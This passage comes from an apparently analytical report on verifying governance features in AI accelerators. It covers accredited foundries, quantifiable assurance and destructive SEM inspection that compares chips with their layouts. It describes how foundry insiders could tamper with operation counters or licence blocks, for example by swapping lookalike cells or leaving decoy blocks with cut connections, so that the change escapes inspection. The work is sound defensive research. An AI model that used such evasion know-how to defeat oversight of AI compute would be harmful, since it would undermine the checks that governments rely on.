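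Most thieves of this kind have an obvious personal motive. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a former engineer at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya in August 2026 for allegedly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China. A stolen process document may help an engineer get hired, but a weakened counter in somebody else's chip is worth money only if a government or another buyer has asked for it.

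TSMC's internal investigation detected the deputy manager's copying, and the company recovered all the duplicated documents, according to prosecutors cited in Reuters' *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*. That is an encouraging sign about TSMC's monitoring, but the public only hears about insiders who get caught. An employee who edited a layout would not have to take any documents home, so TSMC would have to notice the edit itself.

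## Accredited domestic foundries as the defense answer

The US Department of Defense has worried about tampering at the factory for more than two decades. Its main response has been to vet manufacturers by examining their staff, buildings and procedures. It then requires contractors to have certain sensitive chips made only by companies that pass, which are called accredited foundries. If an accredited foundry made a chip with a governance feature, the verifier could rely on the department's judgment of the people who handled the chip.

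### Why the program began

In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry Program the next year.

As chip production moved to Asia, officials feared that a foreign manufacturer might corrupt a chip or copy secrets from its design. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Mak (2015) explains that the Department of Defense treats the first danger as a risk to integrity and the second as a risk to confidentiality. Brett Hamilton, who worked on trusted chips at a Navy laboratory, told the same hearing that changing one transistor might be enough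 to make something fail, Federal News Network reported.

The department also had trouble getting anyone to make its chips. It needed small numbers of unusual parts, some of them for decades, while commercial manufacturers wanted large orders for products they would soon replace. Besides security, the program therefore offered contractors guaranteed access to a factory.

### What accreditation certifies

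The U.S. Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits the suppliers. Its *Trusted Supplier Program* lists design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing among the services covered, along with the brokers who handle chips between companies. In certain important systems, contractors must use accredited suppliers for any chip designed, made or tailored for a specific military purpose. The rule does not apply to ordinary commercial chips.

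A supplier needs security clearances for its facility and staff, Mak reports. Clearance normally requires US citizenship and a background investigation. According to I-Connect007, a trade publication, DMEA audits the supplier's procedures while the Defense Department's security agency inspects the site. DMEA then reviews each accreditation annually, according to the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022).

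The supplier must also maintain a chain of custody, meaning it can account for the chips from one handover to the next. For a governance feature, a complete chain would run from the designer's finished layout through the masks and wafers to the packaged chip. If a layout changed along the way, investigators would at least know whom to question.

Accreditation certifies a foundry's process and does not involve opening a chip, so it gives a verifier evidence about how people at the foundry are supposed to work but no direct evidence about the circuit in a particular chip. DMEA says trusted suppliers will prevent tampering. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) is more skeptical. Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, reports the consensus of a panel of 27 experts. They found that the program mainly protects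 secrets and "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice keeps the chips sound. They wrote that it was reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted production, but impossible to prove.

That is a serious limitation for AI governance, where integrity usually matters more than secrecy. If the design of the governance hardware is public, as it would be under several proposals, a verifier gains little from a foundry that keeps layouts secret unless its precautions also stop people from changing them.

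### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

When the program began, IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the department and the intelligence agencies needed, so the NSA gave it a contract without competitive bidding. In 2006 the program expanded to companies with older technology. By August 2014 it had 64 accredited suppliers, but only 16, including IBM, could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that contractors made little use of the others because they lacked IBM's technology.

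The department had been warned that this was risky. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises it, concluded that the department had no overall vision of the chips it would need and dealt with supply problems only as they arose. The strategy the department later adopted addressed integrity and confidentiality, but not dependence on one company.

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries. Chip manufacturing had become such a poor business for IBM that it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the factories, according to Coleman. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States but belonged to an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. The deal cleared US regulatory review and closed in July 2015, making a foreign-owned company the Defense Department's only source of advanced trusted chips. GAO looked for alternatives and found none available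 in the near term.

GlobalFoundries kept the work but fell behind the leading edge. Engineers identify a manufacturing process by its node, such as "12 nanometers". The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller one generally means a denser circuit. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometer process, leaving only TSMC, Samsung and Intel pursuing the most advanced logic. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in March 2023. As of Coleman's review that August, the department had no plan to accredit anything more advanced.

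The processes accredited for defense chips have lagged well behind those used for leading AI chips. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a study that Congress requested, considers what would have happened if the department had started building its own AI supercomputer in 2018. The department's security rules would have limited it to 90-nanometer chips, the most advanced the program then supported. Nvidia's leading AI chip that year, the V100, already used a 12-nanometer process. By the time DMEA accredited a 12-nanometer process, Nvidia was selling the H100, which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometer process. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process.

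### Trusting data instead of people

In May 2020 the department's director of research for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would adopt a "zero trust" approach and assume that nothing it bought was safe until somebody had checked it. The new method, quantifiable assurance, would let contractors use commercial factories without requiring every worker to hold a clearance.

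According to the inspector general's report, the office buying a chip analyzes the threats to it, plans countermeasures and justifies any remaining risks. A group of defense laboratories then checks the analysis and the plan. Much of the evidence comes from records that foundries already keep for quality control. Coleman gives the example of a batch of wafers that spends longer than expected at one stage, which might have given someone a chance to tamper with it. The records might also show that the foundry treated one customer's batch differently or made more chips than the customer ordered.

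The method grew partly out of a project to build a new military GPS receiver. Its designers needed a more advanced process than accredited foundries offered, and the department refused to exempt them from the rule. They then analyzed the risks of using a commercial foundry and proposed safeguards. One was to leave the military functions out of the circuit and program them in after manufacture, so the foundry would never see them. Getting permission took more than two years. This safeguard helps keep the military functions secret, but a foundry could still sabotage a general part of the chip, such as its random number generator, without knowing what the chip will do for the military.

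A pilot project tested how well commercial records would work. Two teams of defense contractors designed three chips and sent them to two foundries, and both foundries gave the government the data it requested. Coleman's panel was encouraged, but it found that people had compiled much of the data by hand in inconsistent formats, and that companies were reluctant to share proprietary information. On the separate GPS project, licensing terms kept some blocks out of the design files, so the government could not fully rebuild the design and check it.

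The panel also objected to the method's name. It concluded that people can evaluate assurance from evidence but can't measure or quantify it. Calculating the probability of tampering would require data on how often it happens, and there are no confirmed cases from foundries.

Quantifiable assurance could be quite useful against a lone employee. If someone edits a layout or holds back a batch, records made by others in the company may reveal it. The method is much weaker against the foundry's managers, who control these records as well as the access logs. Coleman acknowledges that it depends on foundries' willingness to supply the information. A foreign verifier would want to collect some of that information with its own instruments, but few foundries would welcome the request because they guard their processes closely.

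### Policy in 2026

Congress had ordered the Defense Department to set security standards for its chips by January 2021 and to buy only chips that met them from January 2023. The department missed the first deadline. In April 2021 the NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its staff and facilities quickly enough. In 2022 a senior defense official told the inspector general that the department could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method gave enough protection. A congressional committee worried that this test might be impossible to meet, since any security model is fundamentally difficult to prove. In 2024 the National Academies said the department was three years behind schedule.

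The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, still requires accredited suppliers for custom chips in the systems the rule covers, according to DMEA's description of the program. DMEA also lists a $3.13 billion contract under which the government can order chips from GlobalFoundries over ten years. Coleman's panel had recommended keeping both approaches, with accreditation to protect classified designs and data checks to look for tampering. In practice, the department still relies on accreditation for the chips it can get from accredited suppliers, and data checks have yet to replace it.

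Neither approach is very relevant to the AI chips the department might buy. An Nvidia accelerator is a commercial product, so the accreditation rule for custom chips does not apply to it. Coleman reports that the vast majority of chips in defense systems are commercial products, and that the department's work on quantifiable assurance had also left them out. However, the National Academies found in 2024 that other policies prevented the department from using many of the most advanced chips, because foreign companies made them abroad.

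### Whether accredited foundries could make AI chips

GlobalFoundries could not make a competitive AI accelerator on its 12-nanometer process. It might make a smaller chip that carries only the governance feature and sits beside an accelerator from TSMC. Making the accelerator itself on an accredited line would require accrediting a much more advanced factory.

Defense officials told the inspector general that such a factory could not succeed commercially under the accreditation rules. It needs specialists from around the world, and the rules favor Americans with clearances. Coleman's panel adds that leading factories are highly automated, so controls designed around people would cost a lot and add little. Automation reduces the number of people who handle wafers, but people still have to maintain the software that runs the machines.

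Officials also complain that the department is too small a customer. The National Academies found that even if the department increased its orders from 10,000 to 100,000 units, they would not cover a modern chip's development costs. AI chip companies can be much larger customers. Nvidia's roughly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023 were about 40 times the larger of those orders. A company that buys on this scale could ask for a secure production line and expect the foundry to take the request seriously, especially if the US government made such a line a condition of selling the chips.

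One factory could make a large share of AI chips. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of the H100's, so 4 million chips need roughly 67,000 wafers if every die works. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona plant for 20,000 wafers a month, which would be enough to make all 4 million in under four months, or in about seven if only half the dies worked. Production has grown since 2023 and newer accelerators use more silicon, but a government would still have only a few factories to watch.

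Cost is also less of an obstacle for AI chips than for defense chips. The National Academies put the extra cost of manufacturing in the United States at 20 to 30 percent. If a wafer costs $20,000 and half its 60 dies work, each good die costs about $670, and a 30 percent increase adds $200. An H100 costs about $30,000 by the replacement estimate given earlier, so the increase is less than 1 percent of the price. Clearances, guards and separate handling would add more, and separate batches could slow the factory down, but an AI company could probably afford these measures.

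### The new American factories

Since the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States has spent heavily on bringing advanced chip production to the country. According to the National Academies, it had no capacity to make logic chips below 10 nanometers in 2022. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometer chips in Arizona at the end of 2024 and has promised to invest a total of $165 billion there. The wafers it makes there for Nvidia belong to the same broad generation as the H100.

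Packaging has moved to the United States more slowly than chip fabrication, so Nvidia's first Arizona-made dies still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 but did not expect to start production until early 2028. In January 2026, TSMC said it was applying for permits to build its own advanced packaging plant there.

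Where a chip is packaged may matter more for security than where its wafer is made. Coleman's panel rated the risk of tampering as high during packaging, testing and configuration, but only medium to low during mask-making and wafer fabrication. The panel thought that altering an advanced chip during fabrication without detection would be extremely difficult for an adversary, and that the department had put too much effort into protecting that stage.

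This judgment deserves weight because the panel included people from industry and government as well as academics. But it concerned the department's own purchases, and it probably applies better to an attack by an outsider or a single employee than to one involving the foundry's managers. It gives a US verifier worried about Chinese agents a reason to be uneasy about sending Arizona's wafers across the Pacific for packaging. A verifier that distrusts TSMC's managers, or whoever influences them, also has to worry about the wafers themselves.

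Samsung is building its advanced American plant in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, and Elon Musk said the Taylor plant would produce Tesla's next AI chip, the AI6. That would make the plant a second source of advanced AI chips in the United States, though Tesla designs chips mainly for its own cars and robots. Samsung's final federal award, in December 2024, covered production and research at Taylor but left out an advanced packaging plant included in the earlier plan.

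Intel is the American-owned candidate. The defense department paid for prototypes on Intel's most advanced process, 18A, for which Boeing and Northrop Grumman designed test chips. Then in September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program meant to give the department trusted production of leading-edge chips. Intel started making its own processors on 18A in Arizona in 2025, and it has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico, so it could make and package a chip without sending it abroad. The memory would probably have to come from somewhere else.

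Secure Enclave is the closest the United States has come to combining accreditation-style security with a process suitable for AI chips. But its funding is for defense needs, and moving an accelerator from TSMC to Intel would require an expensive redesign for a different process, which takes years.

### A Taiwanese factory in Arizona

Suppose that DMEA considered accrediting TSMC's Arizona plant for AI chips. Is it a domestic foundry?

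A foreign-owned foundry on US soil has a good legal claim to count as domestic. The FBI can search the building and question the staff, and a US court can order the company to hand over its records. An engineer who weakened a chip's operation counter would face prosecution in the United States. In Taiwan, the United States would have to ask the local authorities for help, though recent convictions there suggest they take crimes against TSMC very seriously.

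The owner is foreign, but foreign ownership alone doesn't rule out accreditation. GlobalFoundries also had a foreign owner when it inherited IBM's work, and Semiconductor Digest reports that DMEA later accredited the company's factory in Malta, New York. Foreign-owned companies can hold US security clearances if they accept arrangements that keep the parent company away from classified work, often by putting that work in a subsidiary with American directors.

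TSMC would be a harder case than GlobalFoundries, where the United States had to keep a foreign investor away from factories that an American company had built and staffed. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, transfers them to its Arizona plant and has sent many experienced engineers there to get production running. The United States would have to keep Taiwanese engineers away from a process that they invented and know best. It could more easily restrict the layout files and masks to cleared staff, but the plant would still need outside help when the process went wrong.

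The National Academies concluded in 2024 that as long as foreign companies lead the industry, the defense department can have a trusted chip or the most advanced chip, but not one that is both. That seems too strong if "trusted" only means safe enough for a particular purpose. The US export office, for instance, mainly needs to know that nobody has weakened a location check to help smugglers. American legal authority over the plant and restricted access to the layout would be good evidence of that, even if some of the engineers came from Taiwan.

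### What a verifier gains

For an American verifier, the best argument for accreditation is that it reduces how many people could carry out an attack. An insider needs access to the chip's layout, and a foundry can limit that access to a small group of vetted employees without disturbing the rest of the factory. Industry advocates also like accreditation for its consistency. Chesebrough (2024), in slides for a defense conference, notes that it applies known criteria across the entire supply chain. That coverage could help with AI chips, because an attacker who finds the foundry well guarded might try the packaging plant instead. The Defense Department has already started to extend accreditation to packaging. Defense and Munitions reports that SkyWater, an American chipmaker, won accreditation for a Florida site where the department is paying up to $190 million to expand packaging.

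Critics object that a clearance does not make a person loyal. Aldrich Ames had one throughout the years he sold CIA secrets to Moscow, and an engineer may pass a background check years before anyone tries to recruit him. Cleared staff also have the access an attacker needs most. These are fair objections to relying on vetting alone, but limiting access to a smaller group still helps, because an intelligence service has fewer people to approach and investigators have fewer to suspect. Combining vetting with the data checks described above would help further. A cleared engineer might still be able to edit a layout, but he would have to avoid disturbing records that his colleagues and the customer also examine.

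A rival state has much less reason to trust accreditation. The US government, which China would be checking, writes the accreditation rules, grants the clearances and employs the auditors. Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona could even reduce China's confidence, since the factory would come under direct American jurisdiction. China would probably trust Intel even less. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the company, paid for partly with the Secure Enclave money. Although the government agreed not to take a board seat, Beijing is unlikely to regard Intel as independent.

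Accreditation would make it hard for the United States to meet this objection by letting Chinese inspectors into the plant, because the program exists largely to keep unauthorized people from seeing designs. The export rules that apply to many defense chips also restrict what any foreign national may see. A production line for governance chips could be exempt from those rules if its design were public, but TSMC or Intel would still have manufacturing secrets to protect from the inspectors.

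Interviews with the staff might be easier to arrange. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programs among their six layers of verification for AI agreements, and an agreement could extend both to foundry workers. They caution that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal they are. An accredited foundry is a bad place to try it, because few people would know the secret and the US government would have approved each of them partly for their loyalty to the United States. China would probably learn more from the finished chips, which its own engineers could examine no matter who had made them.

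## Taking a chip apart to compare it with its design

If Chinese engineers wanted to examine an American accelerator for themselves, they would probably begin by taking it apart. Chip companies already do this to investigate faults and to support lawsuits over copied designs. An analyst exposes the circuit, images it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), and compares the images with the layout. An SEM can show details a few nanometers across. The process destroys the chip, but it is the most direct established check of what the foundry made. It is therefore the best test of the sceptic's third premise, that some useful alterations would escape every check the verifier can afford.

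### From a finished chip to a list of suspect cells

The analyst needs a reference to compare the chip with. There may be no chip known to be unaltered, so analysts usually use the designer's layout. A designer such as Nvidia would be reluctant to give that file to a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest that designers might disclose only the relevant parts. They add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips, which may limit the harm from disclosing some of it.

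The layout gives the type and position of every cell, but a cell looks different under a microscope, so the software also needs sample images of each type. It can take these from the chip under inspection. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a safer source, a set of reference cells that the designer would put into unused space on the chip. The analyst would test these cells electrically before using their images as the standard for all the others.

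Next, the analyst has to reach the circuit. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, describes the usual methods. Analysts remove plastic packages with acid, and they can mill off the metal lid that covers some packages with several dies. They often sacrifice one chip at this point, cutting through it to learn what each layer is made of and how thick it is.

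An analyst who works from the front then delayers the chip, removing the wiring one layer at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions, and imaging each layer before going deeper. The surface has to stay flat, and removing slightly too much damages the next layer.

Working from the back is quicker because the analyst has only one layer to image. The analyst removes the silicon under the transistors until they are visible. The work is still delicate because dies are not perfectly level. According to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023), thinning machines can grind a die down to between 0.5 and 1.5 micrometers. Etching or an ion beam can then remove the remaining silicon.

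An SEM covers only a small patch at a time, so a complete picture takes thousands of overlapping images. Al Hasan and colleagues imaged parts of a 28-nanometer chip with the beam resting on each pixel for 3.2, 10 or 32 microseconds. The shortest setting is ten times faster than the longest but gives noisier images, so they trained software to remove noise from the fast images, using the slow ones as a guide. Because this software learns from ordinary cells, a verifier would need to check that it doesn't also remove small alterations.

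Software then stitches the images together by matching their overlaps and aligns the result with the layout. Small errors accumulate over thousands of images. In one experiment, the stitched image was slightly trapezoidal, and the researchers had to correct its perspective before the cells lined up with the layout. Images taken from the back of the chip are also mirrored relative to the layout.

Finally, the software cuts out each cell, compares it with the reference for the cell type that the layout specifies, and flags any that look wrong for a person to check. Karadağ and colleagues expect people will always have to correct some of the software's work, because dust, residue and uneven etching can hide a feature or create a false one. They also note that perfect results require several copies of the same chip.

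A verifier with the layout has a large advantage over most people who take chips apart, because the verifier already knows what should be at each position and only has to confirm that it is there. Much of the research that Karadağ and colleagues review is about working out an unknown circuit from images, where one misread wire can spoil the result.

### What a match proves

A match shows that the imaged layers of that chip have the shapes in the layout. If the analyst worked from the back, this covers the transistors and the vias, which are small vertical connections to the wiring, but not the wiring above them. A foundry could leave every cell in place and reroute one wire, and only delayering from the front would be likely to show the change. Ordinary images can also miss altered doping and fuse settings.

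The layout might not implement the circuit its designer claims, so Baker and colleagues treat checking this as a separate step from comparing the silicon with the layout. Analysts can extract the circuit from the shapes in the layout, or rerun the design software on the original code and see whether it produces the same layout. But the software may give a different result each time, and designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Someone must then look for backdoors in the code, though these further checks matter mainly to a rival state.

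Inspectors can also use delayering to check the small program that usually starts a chip, which the manufacturer writes permanently into the silicon. A malicious version of this program could falsify attestation reports about itself. Baker and colleagues suggest imaging the memory that holds the program. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes similar work on a commercial processor, whose permanent memory became visible at the seventh layer.

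### A test on four chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the backside method on four complete chips. Thorben Moos had designed them and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office also took part.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the layout files instead. A "red team" made ten changes to each file. In four places it replaced a logic cell with filler, the blank cells that occupy unused space, so that the chip seemed to contain an extra logic cell. In the other six it swapped one logic cell for a different one. A "blue team" then looked for the differences between file and chip without knowing what or where they were. Its task was much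 like comparing an unaltered layout with a chip that had been tampered with.

The team thinned the chips with a computer-controlled mill and a chemical etch, then imaged them with a scanning electron microscope. To find added cells, the software looked for vias where the layout had filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's image with a reference image of that cell type.

| Process | Cells | Area imaged | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Software time |
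|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, which a person could review in a day or two. All three changes it missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Added cells were easier to find than replaced ones at every size because their vias stand out against filler.

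Dirt was a serious problem, with debris or dust affecting 161 cells across the four chips. Ruhr University Bochum quotes Puschner as saying that a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. Steffen Becker, who led part of the team, expected better results from a clean room and microscopes made for imaging chips.

A verifier would most need to know the detection probability per chip, which is the chance that inspecting one altered chip reveals the alteration. The test gives only a rough estimate, because three detections in six attempts at 28 nanometers are compatible with a true rate for single swapped cells of anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. A Trojan that needs several swaps is easier to catch. With an independent 50 percent chance of noticing each of three swaps, an analyst would have an 87.5 percent chance of noticing at least one. But the red team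 chose its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out how much a careful attacker would gain. They also wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometers came from poor images or from the cells themselves. Better microscopes would solve the problem only if poor images were the cause.

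Their similarity measure reduces each cell to the positions of its vias, which show up as bright dots in images taken from the back of the chip. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples from the chip and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed most dust and noise. They then laid one type over another and counted two vias as matching if they were close enough together. The similarity score is the share of the two cells' vias that match, and a score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. For two versions of a simple logic cell, 12 of 16 vias matched, giving a score of 0.75.

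The researchers compared pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, since a wider cell would not fit in the other's place. Most pairs were easy to tell apart. Average similarity scores were between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometers. Five pairs at 28 nanometers scored 1, meaning they looked identical. Four of these paired an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. An attacker could therefore swap one for the other and reverse a signal in the circuit without changing the picture. The 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one identical pair each, and the 65-nanometer library had none.

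Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish these pairs, because their vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues think that imaging the lowest wiring layer from the front would help with some lookalike cells but show little or no difference between cells that are exact inversions of each other. Methods that reveal doping might distinguish those inversions, but would cost much more for a whole die.

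The measure works much better on cells that differ even slightly. When the researchers repeated the 2023 test with it, they found all six replaced cells on every chip, including the three that the earlier method had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometers and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometers. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometers, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometers, where the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The earlier method handles such images well, so the researchers recommend using both.

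They also tested the hardest cases by checking, for every cell in the ten most similar pairs, whether the software would detect a swap with its partner. At 28 nanometers it missed most swaps in the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five. At 90 nanometers it regularly missed swaps only in the one identical pair. The chance of detecting a Trojan on the same chip could therefore be close to 100 percent or close to zero, depending on which cells the attacker swapped.

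Designers can solve this problem by avoiding the lookalike cells. At 28 nanometers, the five lookalike pairs involve nine types of cell. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to exclude all nine from Ibex, the small processor in their case study. The circuit grew by only 0.013 percent, speed fell by 0.047 percent, and power use rose by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the swap would be detectable because the new cell would look different from the one it replaced.

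This is a strong answer to the sceptic on swapped cells, because it costs almost nothing and works even if the attacker knows about it. The designer has to act before manufacture, though, so it can't help with the millions of accelerators already in data centers. A designer could calculate the similarity scores from the library's files without taking a chip apart. But those files usually come from the foundry, so a verifier who distrusts the foundry would also want to image a few real cells.

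### Smaller and newer transistors

Neither study tested a process like those used for AI chips. The H100 uses FinFETs, transistors with a fin-shaped upright channel, which chipmakers introduced at around 22 nanometers. All four chips in the 2023 test had older, flat transistors. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as cells shrink and their patterns become more regular. Their prediction is plausible, but they had only one library at each size, and the 65-nanometer library had more highly similar pairs than the 40-nanometer one.

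The same gap appears in research on recovering circuits from chips. Of the papers Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, only four dealt with FinFETs and none with the newer gate-all-around transistors, which entered production around 2022. They warn that this lag means nobody can properly verify current chips. However, their review leaves out papers mainly about detecting Trojans, and its search ended in December 2025. It also covers only published work, while they say these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain assurance.

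Commercial laboratories take AI chips apart. For TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025), analysts removed a Blackwell package from a server and examined the die inside. A floorplan shows where the large functional blocks are, so the analysis shows that a laboratory can open such a chip and recognize its main parts. It doesn't show that anyone can compare the chip's cells with a layout and find three that the foundry has swapped.

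Independent confirmation would also be useful for the older processes, because Dorschel and colleagues reused the images from the 2023 test, so both studies cover the same four chips. This was possible because Puschner and colleagues had published their images and code, which is unusual in this field. Karadağ and colleagues found published tools or data for only 30 of the 187 papers and could reproduce the main results of seven.

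### A whole chip or one block

The four test chips were also tiny. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists the H100's die at 814 square millimeters. That is about 850 times the area the blue team imaged on its smallest chip. At the same pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of the H100.

A calculation from the number of pixels gives a similar answer. Suppose that each pixel covers a square 5 nanometers across, which would put a few pixels across the narrowest wires. The number of pixels in one layer is then

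814 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 8.14 × 10^14 nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10^13.

At 3.2 microseconds per pixel, the beam takes about 3.3 years to scan the layer, not counting the time to move the chip or refocus. At 10 microseconds, it takes about ten years. With one byte per pixel, the images take up 33 terabytes. A complete check of the transistors and 20 layers of wiring would take one microscope about 70 years, even at the fastest setting.

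Faster methods may reduce these figures. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 4-by-4-millimeter chip, made on a 22-nanometer process, in less than a day. They planned to scan the whole chip quickly at low resolution, then rescan the parts that needed more detail. At that pace, one layer of an H100 would take about 51 days. But their system was still under development, and an H100 has much smaller features.

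Reviewing the flags would also take time. The 2023 test produced about 245 false alarms per million cells at 28 nanometers. If an H100 has a billion logic cells, which is only a rough guess, the same rate would produce about 245,000 false alarms. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 4,000 hours.

A governance feature takes up far less room than the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that each of its licence-checking security blocks would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. At the H100's average density of 98.3 million transistors per square millimeter, one block would occupy about 400 square micrometers:

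400 µm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 4 × 10^8 nm² ÷ 25 nm² = 1.6 × 10^7 pixels.

| Area imaged | Pixels per layer | Beam time at 3.2 µs per pixel | Beam time at 10 µs per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole H100 die | 3.3 × 10^13 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 security blocks | 1.6 × 10^11 | 6 days | 19 days |
| One security block | 1.6 × 10^7 | 51 seconds | 160 seconds |

One microscope could image the transistors and all 20 wiring layers of a single block in under an hour, even at 10 microseconds per pixel. Preparing the chip would take much longer, so the analyst could slow the beam down to get clearer images. A block of this size might have 5,000 to 10,000 cells and produce one to three false alarms, so a person could look at every cell.

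Preparing the chip is also easier when only one area matters. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* describes imaging the processor's permanent memory. Neglecting the rest of the chip made it easier to keep the surface flat over the memory. The paper estimates that capturing and processing the whole layout would have taken several months.

### A genuine block that controls nothing

If inspectors examine only one block, they may find that it is genuine but miss that it has no control over the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues raise this problem for the root of trust, which a dishonest manufacturer could include as a decoy. Every cell in an operation counter might match the layout while the wires leading to it carry signals from only half of the arithmetic units. A licence block might correctly refuse an expired licence but send a stop signal that never reaches the circuits it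 is meant to stop.

The analyst therefore also has to trace the block's connections. For a counter, these include the wires that report each operation and the path that carries the total to the root of trust for signing. For a licence block, they include the wires that stop the chip. Most of these connections run through the layers above the transistors, so images from the back would not be enough. If the wires cross half the die, inspecting only the block and its connections saves much less. The feature is easier to inspect if the designer puts it next to the circuit it controls and keeps the wires between them short.

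Electrical tests can help check the connections. An inspector could let a licence expire and see whether the chip stops, or run a calculation of known size and compare that size with the chip's count. Either test would expose a block with cut wires, but not a dormant bypass activated by a secret signal. To rule out such a bypass, the analyst would have to examine every route around the block, which could involve a large part of the chip.

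Using thousands of licence blocks makes a decoy harder to hide. If each block can stop essential operations by itself, the foundry would have to disconnect nearly all of them, and an analyst who examined a few at random would almost certainly find a broken connection. This advantage depends on the blocks being independent. If they all receive permission through one shared circuit, the foundry could alter that circuit without changing the blocks.

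### Three ways to work in parallel

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways for a verifier to divide the work of inspecting a whole chip. A state with enough money could combine them.

The verifier could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer. For a chip with 20 layers of wiring and one of transistors, technicians would take 21 copies, remove material from each until they reached a different layer, and image them all at once with 21 microscopes. This would reduce the imaging time from 70 years to a little over three. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost $630,000.

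Mixing layers from different chips works well if the foundry altered a mask used for every chip, because every copy then contains the change. It works less well if only a few wafers contain the change. If one of the 21 chips has a change visible in one layer, the verifier would find it only if that chip was used for that layer. A verifier worried about a few bad wafers would learn more from taking one chip apart completely, although that takes longer.

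The verifier could also save time by working on several samples of the same layer at once. Analysts need more than one sample anyway, since dust that hides a cell on one chip is unlikely to hide the same cell on another. How many chips the verifier should choose, and how, depends on what kind of cheating it wants to deter.

Finally, the verifier could divide the work of imaging a single layer, either by slicing the die into pieces for different microscopes or by using a microscope with many electron beams. Baker and colleagues note that some machines for making lithography masks have 260,000 beams each. Those machines write patterns instead of reading them, so they show only that engineers can control that many beams at once. Just 100 beams working at full speed would image one layer of an H100 in about 12 days.

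A government could perhaps afford this, though it would be expensive. Finishing a whole-chip inspection in a year would take about 70 single-beam microscopes. At an assumed $3 million each, they would cost about $210 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimate it would cost to replace 4 million H100s. An inspectorate could use the same microscopes for later chips. It would still have to show that the comparison works on FinFETs, and it would need designers to leave out any cells it can't tell apart in the images.

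## Imaging chips with X-rays and other methods that leave them whole

Delayering destroys the chip, so a verifier can only infer from it what the chips still in the racks contain. That inference is risky if the foundry altered only a few wafers. With a nondestructive method, inspectors could image an accelerator from an American data center directly and then return it to service. A second laboratory that doubted the result could examine the same chip. The owner would lose weeks of use instead of $30,000 of hardware, and might therefore accept many more inspections.

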